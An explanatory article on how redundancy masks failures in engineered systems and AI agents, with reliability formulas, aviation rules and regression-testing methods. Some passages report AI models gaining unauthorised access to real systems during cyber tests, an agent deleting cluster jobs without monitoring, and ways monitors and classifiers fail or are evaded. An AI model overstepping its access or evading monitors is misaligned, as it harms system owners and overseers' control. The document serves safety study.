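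The FAA prefers a practical and reliable monitor where one is possible, and its guide calls scheduled checks undesirable in those cases. Its second choice is a frequent check started by the pilot or the system, such as a self-test at power-up, and its last is a maintenance task at long intervals. The FAA also recognises that complicated maintenance between flights can introduce new mistakes, and that a less frequent check at a proper maintenance facility may be safer in such cases. The valves at Three Mile Island show how a test can disable the system it is meant to protect.

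The rule is better evidence of how engineers think about latent failures than of how many accidents such requirements prevent. Manufacturers already had to meet a similar European rule, and the FAA says most of the US provisions were already in effect through industry practice or special conditions. Comparing accident rates before and after 2024 would therefore reveal little about how many accidents the requirements prevent.

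### How often to test a hidden part

Engineers can calculate how much protection a testing schedule provides, using standard formulas that Lundteigen and Rausand derive in *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, their lecture slides on safety systems. A *channel* is a part that can do the whole job alone, such as one of two shutdown valves on a pipe. Its *unavailability* is the share of time when it would not work if needed.

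Suppose a channel suffers undetected failures at a rate λ of 0.00001 per hour, or one every 11 years or so. Staff run a proof test every τ hours and immediately repair any fault they find. At *t* hours after a test, the probability that the channel has failed is roughly λ*t*. It rises steadily from zero to λτ, so its average is half the final value:

unavailability of one channel = λτ/2

With a yearly test, τ is 8,760 hours and λτ is 0.0876, so the average unavailability is about 4.4%, or 16 days a year.

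If there are two independent channels, the probability that both have failed by time *t* is (λ*t*)². The average of *t*² over the interval is τ²/3, so

unavailability of two independent channels = (λτ)²/3

This comes to about 0.26%. Squaring 4.4% would give only 0.19%, which is too low because the chance of being dead is highest for both channels at the same time, shortly before the next test.

Some failures have a cause that disables both channels. If these make up a share β of each channel's failures, they act like one extra part that can stop the whole system:

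unavailability with common causes = ((1 − β)λτ)²/3 + βλτ/2

When β is 10%, the independent failures contribute 0.21% and the common-cause failures 0.44%, for a total of about 0.65%.

| System | Yearly test | Monthly test |
|---|---|---|
| One channel | 4.4% | 0.37% |
| Two independent channels | 0.26% | 0.002% |
| Two channels, 10% of failures common-cause | 0.65% | 0.04% |

Testing a redundant pair twelve times as often cuts the unavailability due to independent failures by a factor of 144, but cuts the unavailability due to common-cause failures by a factor of only 12. With monthly tests, common causes account for about 96% of the remaining unavailability.

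On the same figures, with yearly tests and independent failures, exactly one channel is dead about 8% of the time, roughly thirty times as often as both are. Checking only whether the pair works as a whole would miss all of these single failures. Much of the second channel's benefit depends on checking the first, since if nobody tested the pair for 20 years, its average unavailability over that period would be about 33%.

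Most tests find no failures. In one of Lundteigen and Rausand's examples, a more reliable part passes an average of about 56 yearly tests before one reveals a failure. When a yearly test finds a failed channel, the failure occurred about six months earlier on average.

These formulas assume that a test finds every fault. In *Imperfect Proof-Testing*, Rausand and Lundteigen divide the failure rate into faults that the test can reveal and faults that it can't. Suppose a yearly test of the single channel reveals 90% of faults, and the other 10% accumulate until a full overhaul after 20 years. The average unavailability over those 20 years is about 12%, instead of 4.4%. The missed faults contribute about twice as much to it as the others because they last much longer.

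Repairs can also leave a system unprotected. Lundteigen and Rausand consider a two-channel system in which staff switch off both channels for a month to repair either one. In this example, repairs cause 57 times as much unavailability as undetected failures do.

The share of common-cause failures is hard to know in advance. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem et al., 2015) reviewed some 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations and suggested values of β between 11% and 20%, depending on the equipment. An earlier industry handbook had used 5% to 7%. In the example with yearly tests, raising β from 5% to 20% more than doubles the pair's unavailability, from about 0.45% to 1.0%. The installations varied widely, and some recorded no common-cause failures for certain types of equipment, so an average may be a poor guide to any one installation.

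### Independently written programs

Two copies of a program contain the same mistakes, so duplication alone does not protect against faulty software. *N-version programming* is meant to solve this by having separate teams write programs to the same specification and taking a majority vote of their results. It works best if the programs fail independently.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether programs written separately to the same specification fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that used simulated radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students were not allowed to discuss the work with one another. Each program had to pass 200 tests before the researchers ran it on a million more.

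The programs were individually very reliable. Six never failed, and even the worst gave correct results on 99% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, compared with about 127 expected if they had failed independently, according to a calculation in Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). Eight programs failed at once on two of the tests.

Some of the shared mistakes came from similar misunderstandings. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles when they should have compared the angles. The two methods are mathematically equivalent here, but they can give different answers when a computer rounds the numbers. Other programmers forgot that three points can form a straight line at an angle of 180 degrees as well as zero. Having programmers at two separate universities did not prevent shared mistakes. The common faults that the researchers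 first analysed all involved programs from both universities.

The experiment used one small problem, and most of the programmers had less than a year of work experience outside their degrees. Knight and Leveson concluded that N-version programming may be less reliable than calculations that assume independent failures suggest, not that it never works. Some proponents of the method criticised the study. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* says that critics described the work inaccurately.

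Ron and colleagues repeated this experiment with coding agents and found that the agents' programs also tend to fail together. They gave the agents the original specification and traced many of the shared failures to parts of it that were especially hard or ambiguous. Knight and Leveson had blamed misunderstandings of geometry and numerical methods, and thought none of the common faults in their experiment came from the specification. The cause matters because a clearer specification would fix an ambiguity but might not help with a problem that most programmers, or most models, find difficult.

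The vote can also hide a decline in one program unless someone records the disagreements. Even that record would not show a mistake that all the programs make.

### Masking as the purpose of redundancy

Engineers add redundancy so that one failure won't stop the system, so masking may not seem like a problem. Aircraft passengers benefit when a second engine makes up for the loss of the first. Removing the second engine would make a fault in the first easier to see, but it would also make the aircraft far more dangerous.

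Engineers usually keep the redundancy and add a way to detect the fault. The FAA's principles of safe design include backup systems, warnings of failure, the ability to check a part's condition, and separation between parts so that one failure doesn't cause another. It says using only one of these principles "is seldom adequate". Even when a failure has no noticeable effect on the aircraft's performance, the crew should receive any information they need to act on it, since they may need to land early if a second failure would be dangerous.

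Road-vehicle engineers make a similar distinction. Microchip's *Abbreviations and Definitions* describes a latent fault as one that would cause harm only in combination with other faults, and that no safety mechanism detects and the driver doesn't notice within a set time. iTeh Standards' *ISO 26262-5:2018*, an international standard, lists a "latent-fault metric" among its measures for judging vehicle hardware. Texas Instruments describes the metric as the percentage coverage for detecting or preventing latent faults. A design with excellent backups can therefore score badly if it doesn't reveal when one of them has failed.

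Redundant parts can also be used to detect failures. Knight and Leveson describe a control system on the Airbus A310 that ran two different programs and continuously compared their outputs. If the outputs differed by more than a set amount, the system disconnected after a short delay, and backup procedures allowed the aircraft to continue safely. This comparison reveals a fault in either program, whereas a majority vote among three programs can hide a fault in one of them.

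Monitors that detect failures can themselves fail or raise false alarms, and a warning during take-off may distract the crew at a dangerous moment. The FAA therefore treats the loss of a warning as a failure in its own right and allows designers to suppress some warnings during critical phases of flight.

The aviation rule's duty in § 25.1309(b)(4) does not apply if the system would meet its safety targets even if the latent failure had already occurred. The manufacturer's safety case then doesn't rely on the part that might have failed, so it doesn't matter much whether that part works. A developer could make the same argument about an agent's search tool if the agent performs well enough without it under all expected conditions.

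### What does not transfer to agents

The proof-test formulas assume a stable failure rate, which can be reasonable for a large number of similar valves. An agent's components don't have one, because they change through updates rather than wear. A search tool may work for a year and then break suddenly because somebody edited its settings or its provider changed the service.

A calendar-based test schedule designed for hardware therefore fits agents poorly. Suppose a developer updates a tool every week, and each update has a 1% chance of breaking it without anyone noticing. If nobody tests the tool until the end of the year, it has a 41% chance of being broken by then. Testing it after every update would catch most such faults immediately, but not faults caused by unannounced changes elsewhere.

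Updates also tend to cause faults that duplication can't mask. Microchip distinguishes random hardware failures from *systematic* failures, which have predictable causes such as a design mistake. It notes that basic redundancy cannot prevent systematic failures because both copies behave in the same faulty way. If an agent's two channels use the same model and an update damages that model, β is effectively 100% for that fault, and the formula gives the pair an unavailability of 4.4%, the same as for one channel.

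The formulas also treat a part as either working or failed, while an agent's component can get worse on some tasks and better on others. Testing a model is less clear-cut than testing a valve because the result depends on which questions the developer chooses.

Developers also can't adopt aviation's numerical targets. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that statistical methods can't establish the extreme reliability that life-critical software needs, and that experiments can't justify assuming that separate versions fail independently at that level. If a system fails on average once in a billion hours, testers would have to run it for more than 100,000 years to expect one failure. Most agents fail often enough for developers to measure their success rates with hundreds or thousands of runs, but the results may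 not hold after the next update.

Developers could more easily adopt the FAA's treatment of independence, because it does not depend on stable failure rates. Under the agency's guide, several failures count as one unless the manufacturer can show they are independent. By that standard, a main model and a fallback model from the same provider would count as one pathway until the developer showed they were independent.

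## Safeguards that cover for one another

An agent's safeguards back one another up much as its tools do. The model's training may lead it to refuse a dangerous request. If it complies, a permission check may block the action, an automatic monitor may flag it, or a human reviewer may stop it. When one safeguard gets worse, the others can still prevent the harm, so the developer sees no incident and has no obvious reason to look for a fault.

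A safeguard that becomes too strict interferes with ordinary work, as when the food-ordering agent stopped placing confirmed orders, but one that becomes too lenient does not. It may even raise the end-to-end success rate, because it blocks fewer tasks.

### Two safeguards and a rare danger

Suppose an agent attempts 100 dangerous actions in every million tasks. Two independent safeguards check each action, and each misses 5% of them. Both miss 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%, so on average 0.25 dangerous actions per million tasks get past both. If an update damages one safeguard so that it misses half, both miss 0.05 × 0.5, or 2.5%, and the average rises to 2.5 per million tasks.

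The risk is ten times higher, but counting incidents would take a long time to reveal it. A healthy pair of safeguards has a 22% chance of missing at least one dangerous action in a million tasks, so one incident is weak evidence of a fault. If one safeguard is damaged, a developer who waits for two incidents needs about 1.2 million tasks for an 80% chance of seeing them, which takes four months at 10,000 tasks a day. If the damaged safeguard missed 10% of dangerous actions instead of half, the developer would need about 6 million tasks, or 20 months, and a healthy pair would have a 44% chance of producing two incidents in that time anyway. Testing the safeguard alone on about 15 known dangerous actions per version would usually reveal the fall in its catch rate from 95% to 50%.

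The safeguards' own records can also help reveal the damage. If the damaged safeguard acts first, it passes 50 dangerous actions per million tasks to the second one instead of 5, and the second catches about 47 instead of about 5. Anyone who tracks the second safeguard's catches will see the change quickly. If the damaged safeguard acts second, its catches fall from about 5 to 2.5 per million tasks. That drop is harder to notice, and a developer could mistake it for an improvement.

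### Incidents that surface late

These waiting times assume that somebody notices every missed action, but Anthropic's experience in 2026 suggests that some go unnoticed. On 30 July, the company disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. It had found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed some relevant transcripts, and that in August the company found a fourth incident, which dated from January. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This wider search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

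The models in those tests ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its released models, so the incidents don't measure how well those safeguards work. But they show that an incident count can stay incomplete for months even when a company is looking for incidents.

Sometimes the first sign of a problem is the harm it causes. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security blogger's reading of the company's disclosures, describes an agent that deleted a large number of jobs on a sensitive computing cluster. No monitor covered the agent, and staff found out because the jobs were gone. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

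An entire safeguard can also be missing without any visible effect. Anthropic uses classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, to block help with biological weapons. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, these classifiers did not run on the company's human-feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026, when about 50,000 people used them. ai.rud.is reports that the setting that turned off the classifiers also turned off the log of what they flagged, which removed the evidence that they were not running.

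Anthropic later searched the transcripts it had kept. Apart from deliberate safety tests, the search flagged 62, and the company found no concerning misuse in them. The vendors' vetting of workers or the model's own refusals may have prevented misuse, which would be masking, or perhaps nobody tried to misuse the model and there was nothing to mask. The missing classifiers weren't strictly a regression, since they had never run on those platforms. Because they weren't running, the eleven months without known harm were no evidence that they worked.

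### When the model's limits are the backup

A dangerous action can also fail because the model isn't capable enough to carry it out. Limited ability then acts as another safeguard, and it may be preventing most of the harm.

In October 2026, METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, assessed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as of July (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). Misalignment here means roughly that a model's reasoning leads it towards actions that a fully informed, reasonable person would find clearly objectionable. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training.

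The reviewers called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their review was fairly lightweight and relied only on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

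The two-safeguard example shows why it matters what keeps the risk low. Ten million tasks contain 1,000 dangerous actions. Suppose the model usually fails to carry out the ones that get past the safeguards, so only a fraction of them cause serious harm. The table gives the expected number of serious harms in those ten million tasks.

| Missed actions that cause serious harm | Both safeguards healthy | One misses half | No safeguards |
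|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.0025 | 0.025 | 1 |
| 1% | 0.025 | 0.25 | 10 |
| 50% | 1.25 | 12.5 | 500 |

In the first row, an agent with no safeguards has a 37% chance of completing ten million tasks without serious harm, so a clean record is only weak evidence that the safeguards work. In the second row, a clean record would be strong evidence that the agent has some working safeguard. But it would hardly help to detect a damaged one, because the chance of a clean record is 98% with both safeguards healthy and 78% with one damaged. In the third row, the damage causes about eleven additional serious harms. Only the model's ability differs between the rows, so a developer can expose an old fault in a safeguard by installing a better model.

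A clean record is still evidence about the overall risk. Earlier, when METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, it agreed that the risk was very low but would have been less confident without weeks of deployment free of major incidents. This use of the record is sound as long as conditions stay the same. To predict what happens when they change, a reviewer has to know which factor is keeping the risk down. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot assessment of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, therefore considers separately what the agents can do, whether they would try to do harm, and whether safeguards would stop them.

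A model's limited ability is a backup safeguard that developers are working to remove. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also reports that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A developer who relies on a model's limits may therefore have trouble telling when those limits no longer offer protection.

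### Anthropic's argument

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", which are broadly abilities to do harm without leaving visible signs. Rather than rely on limited ability alone, the company also argues that harm from the misalignment it knows about is low, that severe and widespread misalignment it doesn't know about is very unlikely, and that its safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from known misalignment.

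The company raised its risk rating from "very low" to "low" even though it thought its arguments probably still supported "very low". According to ai.rud.is, the main reason was testing by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The institute ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times across several models, and in ten runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real targets on the internet. Those tests, too, ran without the models' normal safeguards.

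Mowshowitz's commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* explains that the company treats each kind of risk as the product of three factors: how likely the misalignment is, how much harm it would do, and what share of that harm the safeguards would fail to prevent. A low product can hide a high value for one factor, just as a high success rate can hide a broken tool.

The factors also depend on one another. Anthropic acknowledges that if its models had strong covert capabilities, many of its other claims would also fail. This resembles a common-cause failure, in which one mistaken assumption undermines several safeguards that look separate. Mowshowitz makes a similar objection to Anthropic's claim that its safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophic harm from widespread misalignment that the company doesn't know about. If such misalignment exists, the company's tests have already missed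 it, so its remaining safeguards are less likely to catch it.

That objection seems right to me as a matter of probability, but it doesn't make the remaining safeguards useless. A permission check can block an action even if nobody knows why the model attempted it. The safeguards most likely to fail too are those that rely on the same signs as the tests that failed.

### A second model as a backup

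Developers often use one model to monitor another. For example, ai.rud.is lists Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8 as the models that review records of Anthropic's internal AI use, so Claude models are checking other Claude models. A monitor adds less protection if it misses the same things as the other safeguards.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that two models often choose the same wrong answer. Models from the same company or with the same architecture had more errors in common, but the errors of larger, more accurate models were highly correlated even when both company and architecture differed. A monitor from another company may therefore still make the same mistakes as the agent it checks.

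In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) studied how similarity between models affects supervision. Two accurate models will agree on most answers because both are usually right, so the researchers measured how far the models' mistakes overlapped beyond what their accuracy would predict. Models acting as judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own. Mistakes also became more similar as models became more capable.

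In the two-safeguard example, even a modest correlation between the safeguards' misses raises the number of dangerous actions that get past both. At a correlation of 0.2, a little below the figure Gorbett and colleagues measured between pairs of models, the healthy pair misses 1.2 dangerous actions per million tasks instead of 0.25. After one safeguard worsens, the pair misses 4.7 instead of 2.5. A developer who assumed independence would have underestimated the healthy pair's misses almost fivefold. The total can't exceed 5 while the second safeguard still misses only 5% of dangerous actions. But if both safeguards use the same model, one bad update could make both miss the same half of the dangerous actions, or 50 per million tasks.

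These studies mostly tested models on questions with known answers rather than on spotting dangerous actions. Two models might both fail a hard chemistry question yet differ in which suspicious file transfers they notice. The errors of a model and a simple permission rule may overlap much less than those of two models. To judge the monitor as a backup, a developer needs to measure how often it misses an action that the other safeguard has also missed. In the example, that rate is 5% if the safeguards are independent and 24% if their misses have a correlation of 0.2.

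### Human reviewers who lose practice

A human reviewer is often the last safeguard, and people can lose skills they no longer use. The best-known recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. The usual measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

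Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. At the end of 2021, the centres introduced an AI system that points out possible growths. Doctors then used it for some examinations and not for others, depending on the date. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced with those done without it in the three months after.

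| Examinations | Number | Found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI arrived, without AI | 648 | 22.4% |
| After AI arrived, with AI | 734 | 25.3% |

Unaided detection fell by 6.0 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 points. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for factors such as the patients' age and sex. They suggest that doctors who get used to the system may become less attentive or less practised when they work without it.

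If that is right, the AI system partly masked the decline. A hospital that used AI for every examination would have seen detection fall only from 28.4% to 25.3%, a difference that chance could explain. It would have discovered the rest of the loss when the system was unavailable.

However, the study can't establish that AI caused the decline, because it compared two periods and had no control group of doctors who worked without AI throughout. Venet Osmani, a clinical AI researcher at Queen Mary University of London, pointed out that examinations also rose from 795 to 1,382, and that the extra workload could have lowered detection. Detection with AI was no better than unaided detection had been before, which gives some support to this kind of explanation. Three months also seems a short time for doctors who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies to lose a skill, although their attention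 could lapse faster.

Reviewing an agent's actions is a different job, so the effect may be larger or smaller there, but the same study design would work. A developer could measure how many dangerous actions reviewers catch without the automatic monitor, before they start working with it and again some months later, and compare them with a group that continues without it.

### The case for several layers

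Developers are still right to use several safeguards. A single safeguard that misses half of all dangerous actions lets through 50 per million tasks. Adding a healthy second one cuts that to 2.5 if the two are independent, and to 5 at worst. A safeguard that can only block actions can't directly make the agent more dangerous, but it could do so indirectly if people neglect the other safeguards because of it, as Rasmussen warned about defence in depth.

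Layers also help when harm takes many steps. Anthropic argues that some kinds of catastrophic harm would require a model to think about its plan repeatedly, which gives monitors many chances to notice. Even a weak monitor can therefore be valuable. If a plan takes 50 steps and a monitor has an independent 5% chance of catching each one, it has a 92% chance of catching at least one.

But the protection depends heavily on how much the monitor reads. If the chance per step fell to 0.2%, the chance of catching the plan would fall to about 10%. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic's monitors read all of some kinds of internal traffic but as little as 0.02% of others. The chances also have to be independent. A monitor that doesn't recognise a harmful plan may miss all 50 steps, just as an agent with a wrong file path fails on every retry. Mowshowitz adds that people might dismiss a warning sign because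 it looks like the lesser misbehaviour they already tolerate.

*Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes safeguards Anthropic added after the 2026 incidents, including new classifiers and wider monitoring of its internal agents. One classifier monitors models during reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its behaviour. Anthropic modified this classifier to avoid giving the model an incentive to evade it. Without that precaution, training could gradually make the classifier worse at detecting bad behaviour, and the resulting drop in warnings would look like an improvement in the model.

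Direct tests can find weaknesses that an incident count misses. ai.rud.is reports that a METR staff member spent three weeks in February and March 2026 trying to defeat Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. Anthropic has since fixed some of them.

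## Methods for finding a masked regression, and how well they work

The most direct way to find a masked regression is to remove the backup and test whether the main pathway still works. Easier methods look for indirect signs, such as changes in the agent's behavior or more frequent use of the backup, but they miss faults that don't produce these signs.

### Making one pathway work alone

A proof test for an agent makes one pathway do the whole task. Suppose a developer wants to test the research agent, which has a search tool, a saved memory and a model that already knows a lot. The developer can switch off the search tool and empty the memory but can't delete what the model knows, so some of the questions have to be ones that no model could answer from training. A full procedure could look like this:

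1. Keep a working copy of the old version, including its tool settings and a snapshot of its memory. Run the tests on copies that no customer uses.
2. Write three sets of questions. The search questions concern events of the past few weeks. The memory questions concern facts that the testers invented and told the agent in an earlier session. The knowledge questions concern well-known facts from before the model's training ended.
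3. Ask the old version the search and memory questions with both search and memory off. Discard any question it answers correctly, because the model evidently doesn't need the pathway that the question is meant to test.
4. Test each pathway alone, with the other two disabled. Search gets the search questions with an empty memory, memory gets the memory questions with search off, and the model gets the knowledge questions with both off. Test both versions on the same day, because the web changes.
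5. Disable one pathway at a time to see whether the agent switches between the two that remain.
6. Repeat the knowledge test with the search tool switched on but returning nothing.
7. Compare the two versions' scores on each group of related questions as well as overall.

Step 6 matters because removing a tool and breaking it can have different effects. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* reports that when a tool returns nothing, a model may abandon a correct answer from memory and respond that it has insufficient information. Step 7 reduces the risk that an overall average will hide a regression in a small group of cases. *CASPER* (2026), a method for choosing regression tests, builds on an earlier proposal to track groups of related cases because an overall average is too coarse.

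The next table uses the earlier figures for the search tool (95% when healthy, 50% when damaged) and the model's knowledge (90%), and assumes that memory supplies 40% of answers. It also assumes that failures are independent and that the agent always switches when a pathway fails.

| Pathways available | Healthy search tool | Damaged search tool | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, knowledge and memory | 99.7% | 97.0% | 2.7 points |
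| Search and knowledge | 99.5% | 95.0% | 4.5 points |
| Search and memory | 97.0% | 70.0% | 27 points |
| Search alone | 95.0% | 50.0% | 45 points |

Removing the memory barely exposes the fault, because the model's knowledge is the stronger backup. A developer who disabled only the memory could wrongly conclude that the search tool was fine.

The number of possible on-off settings doubles with each added pathway, from eight for three pathways to 1,024 for ten. Testing ten pathways one at a time takes only ten tests, and testing every pair adds 45. The single-pathway tests show whether each pathway works, while the pair tests show whether the agent switches between pathways and whether two pathways fail on the same tasks. If each test takes 140 runs per version, which is enough to detect a fall in success rate from 95% to 85%, testing three pathways one at a time on two versions takes 840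 runs, compared with 2,240 for all eight settings.

### How well proof tests work

The best evidence for this approach is still Khoeurn and colleagues' database experiment, in which losing a tool lowered measured performance by 3.2 points with the backup in place and by 56.8 points without it. Other researchers have shown how to keep a model from relying on its own knowledge, but they compared models or conditions rather than an agent before and after a fault.

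Recent facts work well but take a lot of effort to collect. The annotators for *LiveBrowseComp* wrote questions from six regularly updated sources, such as earthquake records and sports results. Three other people then tried each question, and the team discarded it if any of them solved it within 30 minutes. The questions also go out of date, because later models may learn the answers in training.

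Replacing real names with invented ones takes less work. *SynthWorlds* (Gu, Bhat and colleagues, 2025) uses two matching, automatically generated collections of more than 6,000 documents each. One has real names, and the other replaces them consistently, so that Geoffrey Hinton becomes Caleb Ardent and Toronto becomes Metrovale. Without any documents, models scored about 20 out of 100 on questions with real names and almost zero on the same questions with invented ones. When the researchers supplied the right documents among some irrelevant ones, the models did as well or better with invented names, so the renamed questions were not harder to reason about.

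However, the retrieval system, which used a language model to index the documents, found fewer of the right ones under invented names. A low score could therefore mean that the search system relies on familiar names, not that it has broken. Comparing the old and new versions on the same renamed documents would distinguish between these explanations. The method also tests search only within a prepared collection, so it would not reveal a fault in a connection to the live web.

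As a shortcut, some researchers compare an agent's scores with and without its tools. *REDSearcher* (2026), a paper on a search agent, calls this gap a better sign of search ability than final accuracy. But the gap also shrinks when the model learns more. In the two-pathway formula it equals *a*(1 − *b*), where *a* is the tool's success rate and *b* is the model's. If *a* stays at 0.95 and *b* rises from 0.90 to 0.99, the gap falls from 9.5 points to about 1. *AgentHop* (2026) found this pattern in 19 models that answered questions about scientific papers. The models that did best without tools gained least from them, and three scored lower with tools than without. Without tools, ten scored below the 25% expected from guessing, which would make the tools look more useful than they were. A shrinking gap is therefore a reason to test the tool alone, but it doesn't show that the tool has got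 worse.

A developer can also test a new component inside a recorded run. *Chronicle* (2026) replays a past run, executes new code at chosen points and takes everything else from the recording. On six recorded failures, its tests flagged every version that lacked a fix and accepted the fixed versions. Full replay made no model calls and gave identical results 20 times in a row. But a recorded model response can't show how the model would react to a different search result, so replay suits tests of tools and code better than tests of the whole agent.

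### Comparing how two versions behave

An agent that compensates for a fault may take more steps or use different tools even when its answers stay correct. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) looks for such changes by turning the record of each run into a "fingerprint" of 14 numbers. These numbers describe which tools the agent used, how many steps it took, how long its output was, whether it recovered from errors and how much the run cost.

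To compare two versions, Bhardwaj uses Hotelling's *T*² test, which extends the ordinary *t*-test to several measurements at once:

*T*² = [*n*₁*n*₂/(*n*₁ + *n*₂)] × **d**ᵀ**S**⁻¹**d**

Here *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of runs of the two versions, **d** lists the differences between their averages, and **S** records how much each measurement varies and which measurements tend to move together. With one measurement, *T*² is the square of the *t*-statistic. Suppose the average number of searches rises from 4 to 5, with a standard deviation of 1 and 20 runs per version. Then *T*² is 10, well above the threshold of about 4.1 for a 5% false-alarm rate.

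The test is most useful when two measurements usually move together. Suppose searches and tokens have a correlation of 0.8. If both rise by half a standard deviation, *T*² is only 2.8, below the two-measurement threshold of about 6.7. If searches rise by half a standard deviation while tokens fall by the same amount, *T*² is 25, even though neither change would be significant alone.

Bhardwaj also uses sequential testing, which checks the evidence after every run and stops once there is enough to decide. Suppose a developer wants to know whether an agent still succeeds 90% of the time or has fallen to 80%. The test keeps a score that starts at zero. After each run, it divides the probability of that result at an 80% success rate by its probability at 90%, and adds the logarithm of that ratio to the score. A success lowers the score by 0.12 and a failure raises it by 0.69. With a 5% chance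 of a false alarm and a 10% chance of missing the decline, the agent passes if the score falls to −2.25 and fails if it rises to 2.89, so 20 straight successes or five straight failures would end the test. A test with a fixed number of runs would need about 109 by Bhardwaj's calculation, while the sequential test needs an average of about 52 if the agent is healthy and 34 if it has declined.

### What the 86% figure measures

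In Bhardwaj's experiment, the fingerprint test detected changes 86% of the time, while pass-or-fail tests detected none. The experiment covered four models and three kinds of task, such as customer support. However, Bhardwaj did not introduce any regressions, and every agent passed every task, so the pass-or-fail tests correctly reported no loss of success. The 86% therefore measures sensitivity to differences in behaviour. Experiments with deliberate faults are still in preparation.

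The figure is also hard to interpret without a measured false-alarm rate for the fingerprint test, because the test would be useless if it raised an alarm in 86% of comparisons between identical versions. The paper gives the result as 79% in some places and 86% in others. The runs averaged only about 100 to 560 tokens, depending on the model, so fingerprints from longer tasks might vary much more.

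Bhardwaj's claim of a 100% cost saving applies to the cheapest form of the system, which analyses recorded runs and makes no new ones. However, as the paper explains, recordings of an old version can't reveal a regression in a new version that has not yet run. Recordings can replace new runs of the old version, which roughly halves the cost of a comparison.

A change in behaviour is often harmless or even an improvement. A new model may need fewer searches because it knows more, and a cheaper model changes the fingerprint just by costing less. A changed fingerprint is therefore best treated as a reason to read some runs and test the affected pathway alone. The fingerprint can also miss masking. When the stale search tool returns an old page, the agent may make its usual single search, see no error and give the right answer from its own knowledge. The tools, steps and length can look normal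 because the fingerprint records that the agent searched, but not whether the page supported the answer.

The paper also includes a simpler measure, *tool coverage*, which is the share of an agent's tools that its tests use at least once. Tests often leave some tools unused. If they use only three of ten, no analysis of those runs can find a fault in the other seven.

### Counting how often backups do the work

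Developers can often detect compensation from ordinary logs. Anthropic notes in its testing guide that a fixed set of tasks provides a baseline for response time, token use, cost and error rates. Retries and switches to a fallback are more direct signs that a backup is in use.

If the agent notices every failure of its main tool and switches to the backup, the fallback rate equals the main tool's failure rate. If the search tool's success rate fell from 95% to 85%, the fallback rate would rise from 5% to 15%. Detecting that rise takes about 140 runs per version, the same as testing the tool alone, compared with about 1,550 using the agent's overall success rate.

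This advantage disappears if the agent is bad at recognising failures. If it overlooked wrong values and raised false alarms as often as the agents in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, the same damage would increase the fallback rate only from 28.4% to 31.6%, and detecting the change would take about 3,200 runs per version. But such an agent also masks less of the damage, so developers need to watch the success rate too.

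Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Early Diagnosis of Wasted Computation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Failure-Aware Observability*, measured how well automatic warnings track failure. Their system has one agent that coordinates, one that searches and one that performs operations such as calculations. It issues warnings when agents repeat themselves, find nothing new, lack evidence or hit a series of tool errors. The researchers ran it on 165 questions from GAIA, a benchmark for general-purpose assistants. The counts below are calculated from their totals.

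| Result | Warning | No warning |
|---|---|---|
| No usable answer | 56 | 11 |
| Usable answer | 27 | 71 |

The warnings appeared in 84% of failed runs but also in 28% of runs with a usable answer. The 27 runs that triggered a warning and still produced an answer are the most interesting for finding masked regressions. In one, the agent that carries out operations returned three errors in a row, but the system still gave a usable answer, well supported by evidence it had found. A developer who counted only finished runs would miss these errors.

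These are detection rates for failed runs, not for regressions, because Li and colleagues did not compare two versions. "Usable" means only that the system rated its own answer as fit to give. The researchers used a model to check 30 usable answers against the reference answers, and it marked only 12 as correct. Some of the warnings in usable runs may therefore have pointed to real failures.

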